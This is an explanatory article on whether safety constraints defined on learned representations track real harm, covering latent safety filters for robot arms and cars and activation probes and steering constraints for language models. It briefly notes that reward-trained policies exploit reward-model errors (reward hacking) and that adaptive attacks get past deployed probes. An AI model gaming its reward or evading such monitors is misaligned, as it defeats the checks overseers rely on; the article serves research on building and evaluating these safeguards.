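# Do Safety Constraints Defined in Learned Representations Track Real-World Harm?

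## What a safety constraint in a learned representation is

A safety constraint is a rule that puts certain situations or actions off limits for a machine. Engineers have usually written such rules in terms of quantities they can measure and name, such as the distance between a robot and a wall. A constraint in a learned representation applies instead to the numbers that a neural network (a program trained on examples) computes internally from a camera image or a piece of text. Roboticists build such constraints into safety filters, which check each action a robot is about to take and replace the dangerous ones. Developers of language models use such constraints to flag conversations that turn harmful, or to score answers during training.

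Researchers define constraints this way because many harms have no formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) worked on an easy case and a hard one. In the easy case, a simulated car must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car has failed if p_x² + p_y² < 0.25, where p_x and p_y are its coordinates in metres from the obstacle's centre. In the hard case, a real robot arm must lift an open bag of Skittles off a table without spilling any. Nobody can write that rule in terms of joint angles and camera pixels. Even someone who knew where every sweet lay would need equations for how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table push on one another. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled, so the researchers recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations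 that spilled sweets, labelled the failures by hand, and trained a classifier on the labels.

Text poses the same difficulty. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that a request that would help someone attack a computer network reads much like the everyday requests of network defenders, and somewhat like ordinary coding questions. A list of forbidden words would block the defenders too. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, argue that such rules depend too much on context for anyone to specify by hand, and they learn the boundary from examples labeled only "safe" or "unsafe".

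### Encoders, world models, probes and reward models

An *encoder* is the part of a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, called the observation's *latent representation*. Roboticists usually call this list the latent state and write it z. For language models, the usual term is activations, written h here. For the simulated car, the encoder turned a 128-by-128-pixel image and the car's heading into 544 numbers. Training determined what these numbers represent, and no engineer assigned one to the distance to the obstacle. If the list encodes that distance, the information may be spread over many of the numbers.

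A *world model* adds prediction to the encoder. Given a latent state and an action, it computes the expected next latent state. Suppose the gripper holds the bag by its closed end and the proposed action is a sharp pull upwards. A good world model predicts a latent state like those of images with sweets on the table, so the robot can predict the spill without pulling the bag.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a probe to turn activations from a middle layer of the company's Gemini model into a single score as the model processes a user's prompt. If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing its answer. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The company now runs such probes on public versions of Gemini.

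A *reward model* is trained on human or AI judgements to give an answer a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design as a language model with one small linear layer on top, which converts the final activations into a score r. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled with the judge's preference. Training adjusts the network so that σ(r₁ − r₂) matches the probability that a judge prefers the first answer, where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Given two replies to a question about chest pain, for example, the model should give a higher score to the one judges would prefer. Because only differences between scores matter in training, the scores have no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Someone has to choose a threshold,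 or else train another model to maximise the score.

### The question in symbols

Let s be the state of the world, including anything the sensor doesn't record. The sensor turns s into an observation o, and the encoder turns o into z = E(o). A *margin function* l maps z to a number, and a negative number means failure. For the car and the obstacle, an engineer can instead define the margin function directly on the world state, as l(s) = p_x² + p_y² − 0.25. For the bag of sweets, l is the trained classifier, which takes z as input.

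The *real failure set* contains the states s that are in fact harmful. The *latent failure set* contains the values of z for which l(z) < 0. The two sets live in different spaces, and the sensor and the encoder are the only bridge between them. So the question about any constraint of this kind is whether

l(E(o)) < 0 holds exactly when s lies in the real failure set.

The same statement applies to a language model if its terms are read slightly differently. The state s includes who is typing and what that person will do with the answer, while o is only the text. A probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, so l(h) is the threshold minus the score.

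Robots also need an *unsafe set*, which contains the states from which the system will fail whatever it does. It includes the failure set and is usually larger. In another of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. In one 28-step recording, the red blocks had not fallen completely until the last step, and the learned failure classifier flagged only the end. The learned unsafe set already included step 14, when the blocks began to tip. A filter that acts only once the system reaches the failure set is too late, so it has to use the unsafe set, which depends on predictions as well as on the classifier.

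Because the constraint is a function of z, it must classify two world states the same way if they produce the same z. If one state is harmful and the other harmless, the constraint is wrong about one of them, and a better classifier on the same z cannot help. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) concludes that a filter that must stop the harmful case must also stop the harmless one. It also distinguishes two causes: either the encoder dropped the detail that separates the two states, or the image never contained it. A second encoder working from the same image can recover the detail only in the first case.

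### Counting the errors

A *false safe* is a harmful case that the constraint passes, and a *false unsafe* is a harmless case that it blocks. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 50 are harmful.

| | Constraint blocks | Constraint passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 (false safe) | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 (false unsafe) | 855 | 950 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the constraint blocks, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 95 of 950, or 10%. *Precision*, the share of blocked cases that are harmful, is only 40 of 135, about 30%, because harmless cases are far more common. *Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that a constraint would score if it never blocked anything. Google's machine-learning course illustrates the same problem with rare classes,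 using a model that reaches 99% accuracy by always giving the same answer.

All these figures are for one threshold. If the developer lowers the danger score that triggers the alarm, recall and the false positive rate both tend to rise. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. Google's *Classification*, a page of the same course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a harmful one, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of a harmful and a harmless case. If the harmful case has the higher danger score in 45,125 of those pairs, AUROC is 0.95.

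A deployed monitor uses a single threshold, its *operating point*, and can have poor recall there despite a high AUROC. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. The design they chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases.

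How two filters compare can also depend on which class the metric treats as the one to detect. For the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues could compute the true unsafe set exactly, and they used it to compare a filter that worked from images with one that had the car's exact position and heading. The image-based filter passed fewer unsafe states (0.3% of all states, against 1.1%) but blocked more safe ones (2.1% against 0.8%). Their summary figure is the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. It treats "safe" as the class to detect, and it is slightly higher for the filter with exact information (0.987 against 0.984). With "unsafe" as the class to detect, the same numbers give the image-based filter a recall of about 98.6%, against 95.0% for the other, so someone worried mainly about crashes would prefer the image-based filter.

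### Where the match can break

Errors can enter through the labels and sensors before any classifier is trained. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. A filter trained with both an ordinary camera and an infrared one lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter trained with the ordinary camera alone failed to do so in 85% of them, because a colour image reveals little about temperature. Wrong or ambiguous labels cause similar failures, because the classifier has no other information about what counts as harm.

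Even with good labels and sensors, the classifier can learn a cue that merely accompanies harm in the training data. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked a language model to write their training examples, the examples relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes. A probe trained on them could have scored well by detecting those words, so the team rebuilt the dataset and filtered out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

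Safety filters for robots also depend on a world model's predictions of what an action will do, and these can be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car travelled further at each step than the model predicted, and existing filters let it hit the obstacle. In such a case, the filter can act too late even if l classifies every latent state correctly.

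Training fits l to the numbers that one particular encoder produces, so updating the encoder can make the boundary inaccurate. After a developer retrains it, the same image or sentence may produce different numbers, but the boundary is still based on the old ones.

*Optimisation* is the last of these threats. Every learned score is wrong on some inputs. Ordinary use may rarely reach them, but a training process that rewards high scores, or an attacker who tries prompt after prompt, moves towards them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) traces part of the problem to the form of the standard reward model, which produces one number with no measure of uncertainty, from features that can carry accidental correlations. Attackers pose a similar threat to probes. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success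 of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### What a proof about z is worth

Control engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that a system will never leave a safe region. When that region lies in a latent space, the proof is about the latent state z. It guarantees safety in the world only if the labels and sensors are reliable, the classifier relies on a cue that tracks harm, the predictions are accurate, the encoder and classifier still match after an update, and the constraint holds up under optimisation. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a guarantee on the latent system is not immediately useful, because the robot moves in the real world. They work out how large a safety margin is needed to account for prediction error.

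Even a latent model that predicts perfectly can fail to distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example of a system with two coordinates, where the encoder keeps only the first, which stays at zero. If the second coordinate starts even slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and takes the system further into danger. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the system remains safe. The latent state is always the same in both cases, so the latent model predicts it without error, and no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can tell the two cases apart. If the hidden coordinate instead shrinks back by itself, a safety proof in the latent space carries over to the world, provided it includes one margin for prediction error and another for how much safety varies among states that share a latent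 state.

The condition is harder to check for language models because nobody has equations for the harm a conversation will cause. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of robot safety to push a model's activations back into a learned safe region. They describe their guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property".

Conformal prediction can avoid some of these problems. It sets the threshold from held-out examples of real hazards, so that the chance of passing a new one stays below a chosen level. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian show that the bound holds even for a badly trained classifier, though such a classifier typically blocks more harmless actions. The bound still depends on correct labels, an encoder and classifier that have not changed since calibration, and future hazards that resemble the held-out ones. A model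 update can invalidate the calibration, and optimisation against the filter changes which hazards appear.

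## How robot safety filters work inside a learned world model

The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues introduced in February 2025 combines an encoder, a world model and a margin function. The researchers record a robot at work, train the world model on the recordings, label the images as safe or failed, and fit the margin function to the labels. They use the world model's predictions to find which latent states lead to failure, and the filter overrides any action that would take the robot into one of those states. The method for finding them comes from control theory and is older than learned world models. The method is easiest to follow on a car whose motion obeys a known formula.

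### Finding the point of no return

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the unsafe set. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe it as an optimisation problem in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The method scores each possible sequence of actions from a state by the lowest value that the margin function l reaches along the way, which is the closest the system comes to failure. The value of the state, V, is the highest of these scores. If V is negative, even the best sequence enters the failure set, so the state belongs to the unsafe set. Every sequence starts at the present state, so V can never be higher than l at that state, and the unsafe set therefore always includes the failure set.

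Nakamura and colleagues' simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. Suppose it is one metre from the centre of the obstacle and heading straight for it. The obstacle's radius is half a metre, so the car is still half a metre from its edge, and l = 1² − 0.25 = 0.75. But even if the car turns as hard as it can, its path comes within 0.48 metres of the centre, 2 centimetres inside the obstacle, so V is 0.48² − 0.25, or about −0.02. From 1.1 metres away, the same turn would clear the obstacle by 6 centimetres.

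For the falling blocks, the learned V was already negative at step 14, before l turned negative at step 28, but there is no exact solution to check that result against.

Nobody can try every sequence of actions, so engineers solve for V with an equation that looks only one step ahead, the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s after action a. Suppose l is 0.6 in the present state and the three possible actions lead to states with values of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The best action gives 0.4, which is smaller than 0.6, so V is 0.4. If the best action led only to −0.1, V would be −0.1, even though l is 0.6. Repeating the calculation for every state spreads negative values backwards from the failure set to the states from which failure is unavoidable.

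The car's state has only three coordinates, so a computer can store V on a grid and repeat the calculation until the values settle. But the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The car's latent state has 544 numbers, so a grid with just two points per coordinate would need more than 10¹⁶³ points. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates by trial and error.

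That approach works best if the equation has a single solution, and the safety Bellman equation has many. If V had the same very low value everywhere, lower than any value of l, the two sides would still be equal, and every state would count as doomed. The remedy is to mix in a little of the present margin. In the latent space, the equation becomes:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

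The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.9999. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues show in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that the numerical solution to a related discounted problem is unique, so engineers can find it by repeated updates. Discounting makes V slightly too optimistic because it gives some weight to the good margins before a failure. For a state 25 steps before an unavoidable failure, that weight totals about 0.25%.

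Some world models predict a range of possible next states, and the filter averages V over them. This average can indicate safety even when an unlikely outcome would be disastrous. Nakamura and colleagues note that using the worst of several sampled predictions instead would make the filter more cautious.

### From recordings to a filter

For the car, the researchers recorded 2,000 drives with random steering, each up to 100 steps long. They trained the encoder and the predictor together, partly by having the model reconstruct the camera image from the latent state. For the real arm and the bag of sweets, they used a different world model, DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder called DINOv2. They left the encoder unchanged and trained only the predictor. It takes the last three frames and the robot's actions and predicts the encoder's output for the next frame.

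The simulator supplied the labels for the simulated data. The lead author labelled the real arm's recordings by hand, which took about two and a half hours. Sweets stayed spilled once they fell, so each recording needed only one mark. Every frame before the mark counted as safe and every frame after it as failed.

The researchers fitted the margin function to these labels with a *hinge loss*, a penalty that disappears once an example is far enough on the correct side of zero:

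loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − l(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + l(z))

If δ is 0.75, a safe image adds nothing to the loss when l is at least 0.75. It adds 0.25 when l is 0.5, and 0.95 when l is −0.2, which has the wrong sign for a safe image. Failed images follow the same pattern with the sign reversed. Without δ, a function that returned zero for every image would have zero loss. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, a small group of failed images counts as much as a large group of safe ones. But the labels contain no information about how close the robot is to a failure, so an image taken just before a spill has the same label as an image of an untouched bag.

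Training V requires no further use of the robot. A reinforcement-learning program tries out actions in the world model instead of the real environment, a procedure researchers call *imagination*. Each trial starts from the latent state of a recorded image, because an arbitrary list of 544 numbers might not correspond to any image. For the car, a trial ends after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from anything in the recordings. The program learns an estimate of V and a *safety policy*, which chooses the action with the highest value.

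In use, a *task policy*, which can be a trained network or a person with a controller, proposes each action. The world model predicts the next latent state z′, and the filter allows the action if V(z′) is above a threshold ε. Otherwise the robot carries out the safety policy's action. In theory a threshold of zero is enough, but the researchers set it to 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 for the real arm to allow for numerical errors and delays. These margins are wide because the researchers had limited l to the range from −1 to 1. On the real arm, the filter ran 15 times a second.

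### Comparing the filter with an exact answer

The simulated car, a standard test problem called the Dubins car, is the only one of the three tasks with a known unsafe set. The table compares that set with the two learned filters. One filter was given the car's exact state and the true formula for failure. The other was given only the camera image, the heading and a learned margin function. Both used the same reinforcement-learning program, so if the image-based filter performs worse, the cause must be its learned world model or margin function.

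| | Exact state | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, passed (share of all states) | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe, passed: false safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe, blocked: false unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe, blocked | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| F1, with "safe" as the class to detect | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| False safes as a share of unsafe states | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| False unsafes as a share of safe states | 1.0% | 2.7% |
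| Starts from which the safety policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter misses the smaller share of the unsafe states, between about 1.1% and 1.6%. The share can only be given as a range because the published figure of 0.3% is rounded.

A filter must also get the car away from danger, and the image-based filter did this worse than the other one, although it was better at detecting danger. The researchers let each safety policy drive from 250 starting states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy hit the obstacle ten times, and the other policy hit it four times.

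The match also depends on what the recordings contain. In another test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on drives in which the car went straight or turned left. The resulting filter was too cautious, marking states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Leaving failures out of the recordings is more dangerous, because a filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. The researchers conclude that the training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

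### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In the block task, the arm must lift a green block without knocking over the red ones, though it may touch, push and tilt them. The researchers had trained the task policy with a penalty for toppling, yet it knocked over at least one red block in 18 of 50 runs (36%). With the latent safety filter, this fell to 10 of 50 (20%), and the arm lifted the green block safely in the other 40 runs. The researchers also tested SQRL, a filter that estimates the risk of failure and rejects actions above a chosen limit. Violations occurred in 28% of runs with a limit of 0.1. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced violations to 22%, but the arm never lifted the green block in 70% of runs.

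With only fifty runs, the 95% confidence interval for the latent filter's reduction is roughly −1 to 33 percentage points if the runs are independent, so the data are only just compatible with no effect.

For the real arm, the researchers deliberately built a dangerous task policy. They sealed the bag's opening and demonstrated 100 lifts by the closed end, so no sweets fell out. When they tested the policy on an open bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those runs lost a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents. A second task policy, trained on 100 careful lifts, spilled one sweet in one of 15 runs, with or without the filter. These figures cover only runs in which the gripper caught the bag.

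A person also controlled the arm with a virtual-reality headset. The filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end and slowed sideways movements. It did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The training recordings for this filter showed only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. To test it on unfamiliar scenes, the researchers replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill. The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and more papery. With the classic M&M's, it began to override the motion before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder produced similar latent states for all the bags, while the predictor had learned only how Skittles bags move. If so, the latent failure set was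 still correct for the new bags, but the unsafe set was wrong.

### Why a classifier makes a poor margin

The filter described so far intervenes only when an action would bring V down to the threshold. It then replaces the whole action with the safest one available. This can prevent a spill, but it can also stop the robot from completing its task.

*Control barrier functions* allow gentler corrections. A barrier function B is positive in a safe region that contains no failed states, and from every state some action must satisfy

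B(s′) ≥ α B(s)

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. With α = 0.9, B may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. From B = 1 it may fall to 0.9, and from B = 0.1 only to 0.09. The system can approach the boundary of the safe region, but each step towards it must be smaller than the last. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the task policy's proposal. An exact V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is already a valid barrier function, so it seems natural to use the learned V in the same way.

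*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly when l is a classifier. The hinge loss produces a margin that is almost flat across the safe region and drops sharply at the edge of the failure set, and V takes the same shape. Careful and risky actions then get nearly the same score until the robot is very close to failure, so the filter has no basis for choosing between them.

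The team proved a limit on how steep V can be. Let L_l be the steepest slope of the margin function, L_V the steepest slope of V, and L_f the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states that undergo the same action. If γL_f is less than 1, then

L_V ≤ L_l × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

If no step stretches distances, V is at most as steep as l. More generally, halving the slope of l halves the limit on the slope of V. A gentle margin is therefore enough for a gentle V, but the evidence that a steep margin always produces a steep V comes from the team's simulations, not from this bound. The condition is also very strict. At γ = 0.995, the paper's listed setting, a step may stretch distances by no more than about 0.5%. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees a latent space will meet this condition, and that contact between objects can make the bound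 weak.

Their remedy needs no new labels. During training, they take one safe and one failed latent state, pick a random point on the line between them, and penalise l if its slope there differs from a small target value. A hinge term keeps the zero of l at the boundary between the labels. They also take half of the training runs for V from a task policy. The earlier program trained mostly on the safety policy's cautious actions, so its estimates were poor for the bolder actions that a task policy proposes.

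On simulated drives past two obstacles, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in l from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score rose from 0.981 to 0.991, but it again treats "safe" as the class to detect. False safes rose from 0.63% to 1.0% of all states, so the smoother margin labeled about 7% of the failed states safe, compared with about 5% for the plain classifier. The complete filters still kept the car clear of the obstacles in all 100 drives with the smoother margin and in 97 with the plain one, compared with 41 without a filter.

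On the real arm, the team ran 60 trials for each method, 20 from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with smoother margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the smoother margin made the robot more useful without changing its safety record. The practice runs with the task policy did matter for safety. In a separate test with a fixed dangerous motion, a barrier trained without those runs let the arm spill sweets in 20% of trials.

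### Training a barrier directly

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, train a barrier function B from examples instead of calculating V. Their simulated arm must plan a path around a cylinder. Its latent state is seven numbers that encode the arm's joint angles and hand position, without camera images. The training loss has two hinge terms like those above and a third that penalises steps on which B falls too fast. If a planned step breaks this limit, the planner shifts it in the direction that increases B fastest. An independent geometric simulator then checks every finished plan for collisions, so the latent constraint can be compared directly with the real failure set.

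With one fixed obstacle, the barrier-based planner reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of 500 trials, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 settings of a planner with a collision classifier. A barrier trained for four possible obstacle positions had a success rate of 83.8%. With the fixed obstacle, 18% of the barrier-based plans still ended in a collision. The correction assumes that B changes at a constant rate over a short distance, and a small step in the latent space can correspond to an unsafe movement of the arm.

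With obstacles of random size and position, the success rate was only 33.0%, and about 60% of the plans collided. The older planner with a classifier did clearly better on this most general task, succeeding in 70.5% of 1,000 random scenarios under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the low success rate to having too few training examples for so many kinds of obstacle, and to taking those examples from a planner that ignored obstacles. During the random tests, the average value of B before correction was −0.28, well inside the region marked as unsafe. A barrier function can keep a system inside the safe region, but it isn't designed to bring the system back. If each value of B must be at least nine-tenths of the previous one, a B of −0.28 only has to rise to about −0.25, which is still unsafe.

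### What the assurance covers

A valid barrier function comes with a proof that the system can stay in the safe region. The learned versions lack that proof because the encoder, predictor and barrier are all approximations. The theory does give a safety margin to cover prediction errors, which Lutkus and colleagues derived and Mootz and colleagues write as L × e / α, where e is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is the barrier's steepest slope, and α is now the rate at which the barrier value may fall. A steep classifier is therefore a problem for the proof as well as for the robot's movements, because even a small prediction error requires a large margin. *From Points to Sets* (2026) handles uncertainty about the latent state itself by evaluating the barrier over a set of possible latent states and using the worst result.

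Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution for V in their original filter would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Later systems relax some of the filter's other restrictions, but they all still depend on what information the encoder keeps. AnySafe lets users change the constraint while the robot is running, UNISafe accounts for the world model's uncertainty, and Cao and Bansal adapt the filter when predictions turn out to be wrong.

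Mootz and colleagues published an experiment in November 2026 that shows how much information an encoder can lose. A ball rolls through a U-shaped maze containing a block that the camera can see. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter based on the world model's latent state classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. The encoder had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without retaining information about the block. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the filter then classified both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, it did so in 86%.

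All three filters came close to their target of passing about 2% of hazardous actions. But most hazards in the maze were collisions with walls. Among the hazards caused by the block, the filter based on the world model's latent state passed 15%, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder.

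## How safety constraints are placed on a language model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations (h), correspond to a robot's latent state z. Some constraints on them are probes, which only detect danger and leave another part of the system to respond. Others change the activations while the model is writing, much as a safety filter changes a robot's action. All the constraints described here classify the current activations and don't use a world model to predict where the next few sentences will lead.

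### Linear probes

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(θ · h)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. If a model computed only two activations per token, 1.5 and 0.5, and the weights were 2 and −1, the total would be 2.5 and the score about 0.92. All the points with the same total lie on a straight line, or in higher dimensions on a flat surface called a hyperplane, so a linear probe always has a flat boundary. Training the probe changes only θ, not the language model.

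Researchers must choose which layer a probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B layer by layer, using part of their data for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, which had performed best in an earlier round of tests. At that layer, the model computes 8,192 numbers per token.

A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. The table applies five rules to an invented text of four tokens. The tokens' totals before σ are −2, −1, 5 and −2.

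| Rule | Combined total |
|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0 |
| Highest token | 5 |
| Last token | −2 |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 2 |
| Softmax: a weighted average that favours high totals | 2.1 |

A sixth rule, attention, learns a second list of weights that determines how much each token counts. In one test prompt, the word "jammer" had a high danger score, but the attention weights were highest for "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the text as low-stakes. The attention, softmax and mean rules, which all use every token, worked best in the team's tests. Reading only the last token consistently worked badly, even though its activations can carry information about everything before it.

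The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison applies when the monitored model is already running and the developer can read its activations. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window cannot use a probe.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

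McKenzie and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a probe that needs little compute can work on data unlike its training set. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 training examples from paired situations. In one pair, residents of a coastal town want evidence that a chemical plant is dumping waste, while a teacher wants to revive interest in a school composting project. The examples varied in tone and length and were written in four languages.

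The test data contained about 6,500 examples from six existing collections. Five collections were natural text: conversations with an AI assistant, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The sixth was synthetic and involved a model using software tools.

The attention probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test examples and averaged 0.916 on the six collections. The team also prompted language models to judge the same conversations. Two models with about 1 billion parameters scored 0.71 and 0.77, and one with 27 billion scored 0.945. The paper gives two figures for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970, both higher than the probe's. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language-model monitor caught 55% of the high-stakes cases, and the probe caught 43%.

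These scores are for fairly clear cases, because the researchers removed examples that GPT-4o rated as middling or uncertain. They also balanced each test set so that half the examples were high-stakes. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well partly by learning what GPT-4o tends to label as high-stakes. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o in 87% of the cases they checked and with each other in 78%.

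The probe did much better on the six collections than a classifier that used only word statistics, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words. But individual words could still cause errors. The probe rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It also did badly on the mental health posts, where it wrongly rated very short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" as high-stakes. In some conversations with software tools, the stakes depended on facts outside the text. For example, quoting a share price is routine in most settings but can be high-stakes when a financial firm trades on the answer.

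McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe should be a first stage of monitoring. They gave a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, then averaged the two scores. This performed as well as the larger model alone, with less than half the computation. Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted monitor.

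### The Safety Polytope

When a probe flags a possible problem, the system can refuse, call a monitor that uses more compute, or alert a person. Chen and colleagues wanted the constraint to also correct the model's answer. Their method, the Safety Polytope, combines many linear boundaries into a single safe region. A polytope is a region with flat sides, like a cut gemstone but usually with many more dimensions.

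The method first passes h through one extra trained layer, the concept encoder, which turns it into 16,384 numbers f(h), many of them zero. Each side of the polytope, or facet, has its own weights φ_k and threshold ξ_k. An activation is safe if it satisfies every one of these conditions:

φ_k · f(h) ≤ ξ_k

Each condition defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The safe region is where all the half-spaces overlap. The margin function l(h) is the smallest value of ξ_k − φ_k · f(h) across all conditions, so it is negative if any condition fails.

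For training, let v_k = φ_k · f(h) − ξ_k, the amount by which an example breaks condition k. The main part of the loss is a hinge loss like the one for robots, with a safety margin δ:

safe example: sum over all facets of max(0, δ + v_k)

unsafe example: max(0, δ − v_j) for one assigned facet j

Suppose δ is 5 and there are two facets. A safe example with v-values of −7 and −3 adds nothing to the loss for the first facet and 2 for the second, because it is inside the second boundary by only 3. An unsafe example with values of −7 and 4, assigned to the second facet, adds 1 because it is outside that boundary by only 4. To add nothing, a safe example must be inside every boundary by at least 5, while an unsafe example only has to be outside its assigned boundary by that much. The training program first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most, then reassigns some at random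 so that more facets are used.

The only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and each token gets the label of the whole answer. Even so, some facets specialised. In tests on text about child abuse, one responded most to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Many other facets rarely responded to anything in the training data.

During writing, the program checks the activations at layer 20 for each new token. If they are outside the polytope, it looks for the nearest replacement h* inside it:

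minimise ‖h − h*‖₁ subject to φ_k · f(h*) ≤ ξ_k for every k

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute changes in all the activations. The researchers approximate the solution by taking 100 small steps that reduce a combination of the change and the remaining violations, so the result may still be slightly outside the polytope. The model then runs its remaining layers on h* and picks the next token. Activations already inside the polytope stay unchanged.

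### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) changed both the shape of the safe region and how activations are moved back into it. Their BarrierSteer uses four small neural networks, b₁ to b₄, as barriers. An activation is in the learned safe region if all four output at least zero. The networks allow curved boundaries, although on the smallest model tested they have fewer trainable parameters than the polytope (23.6 million against 25.7 million). The training loss follows the same logic as before, requiring safe examples to satisfy every barrier and unsafe ones to violate at least one.

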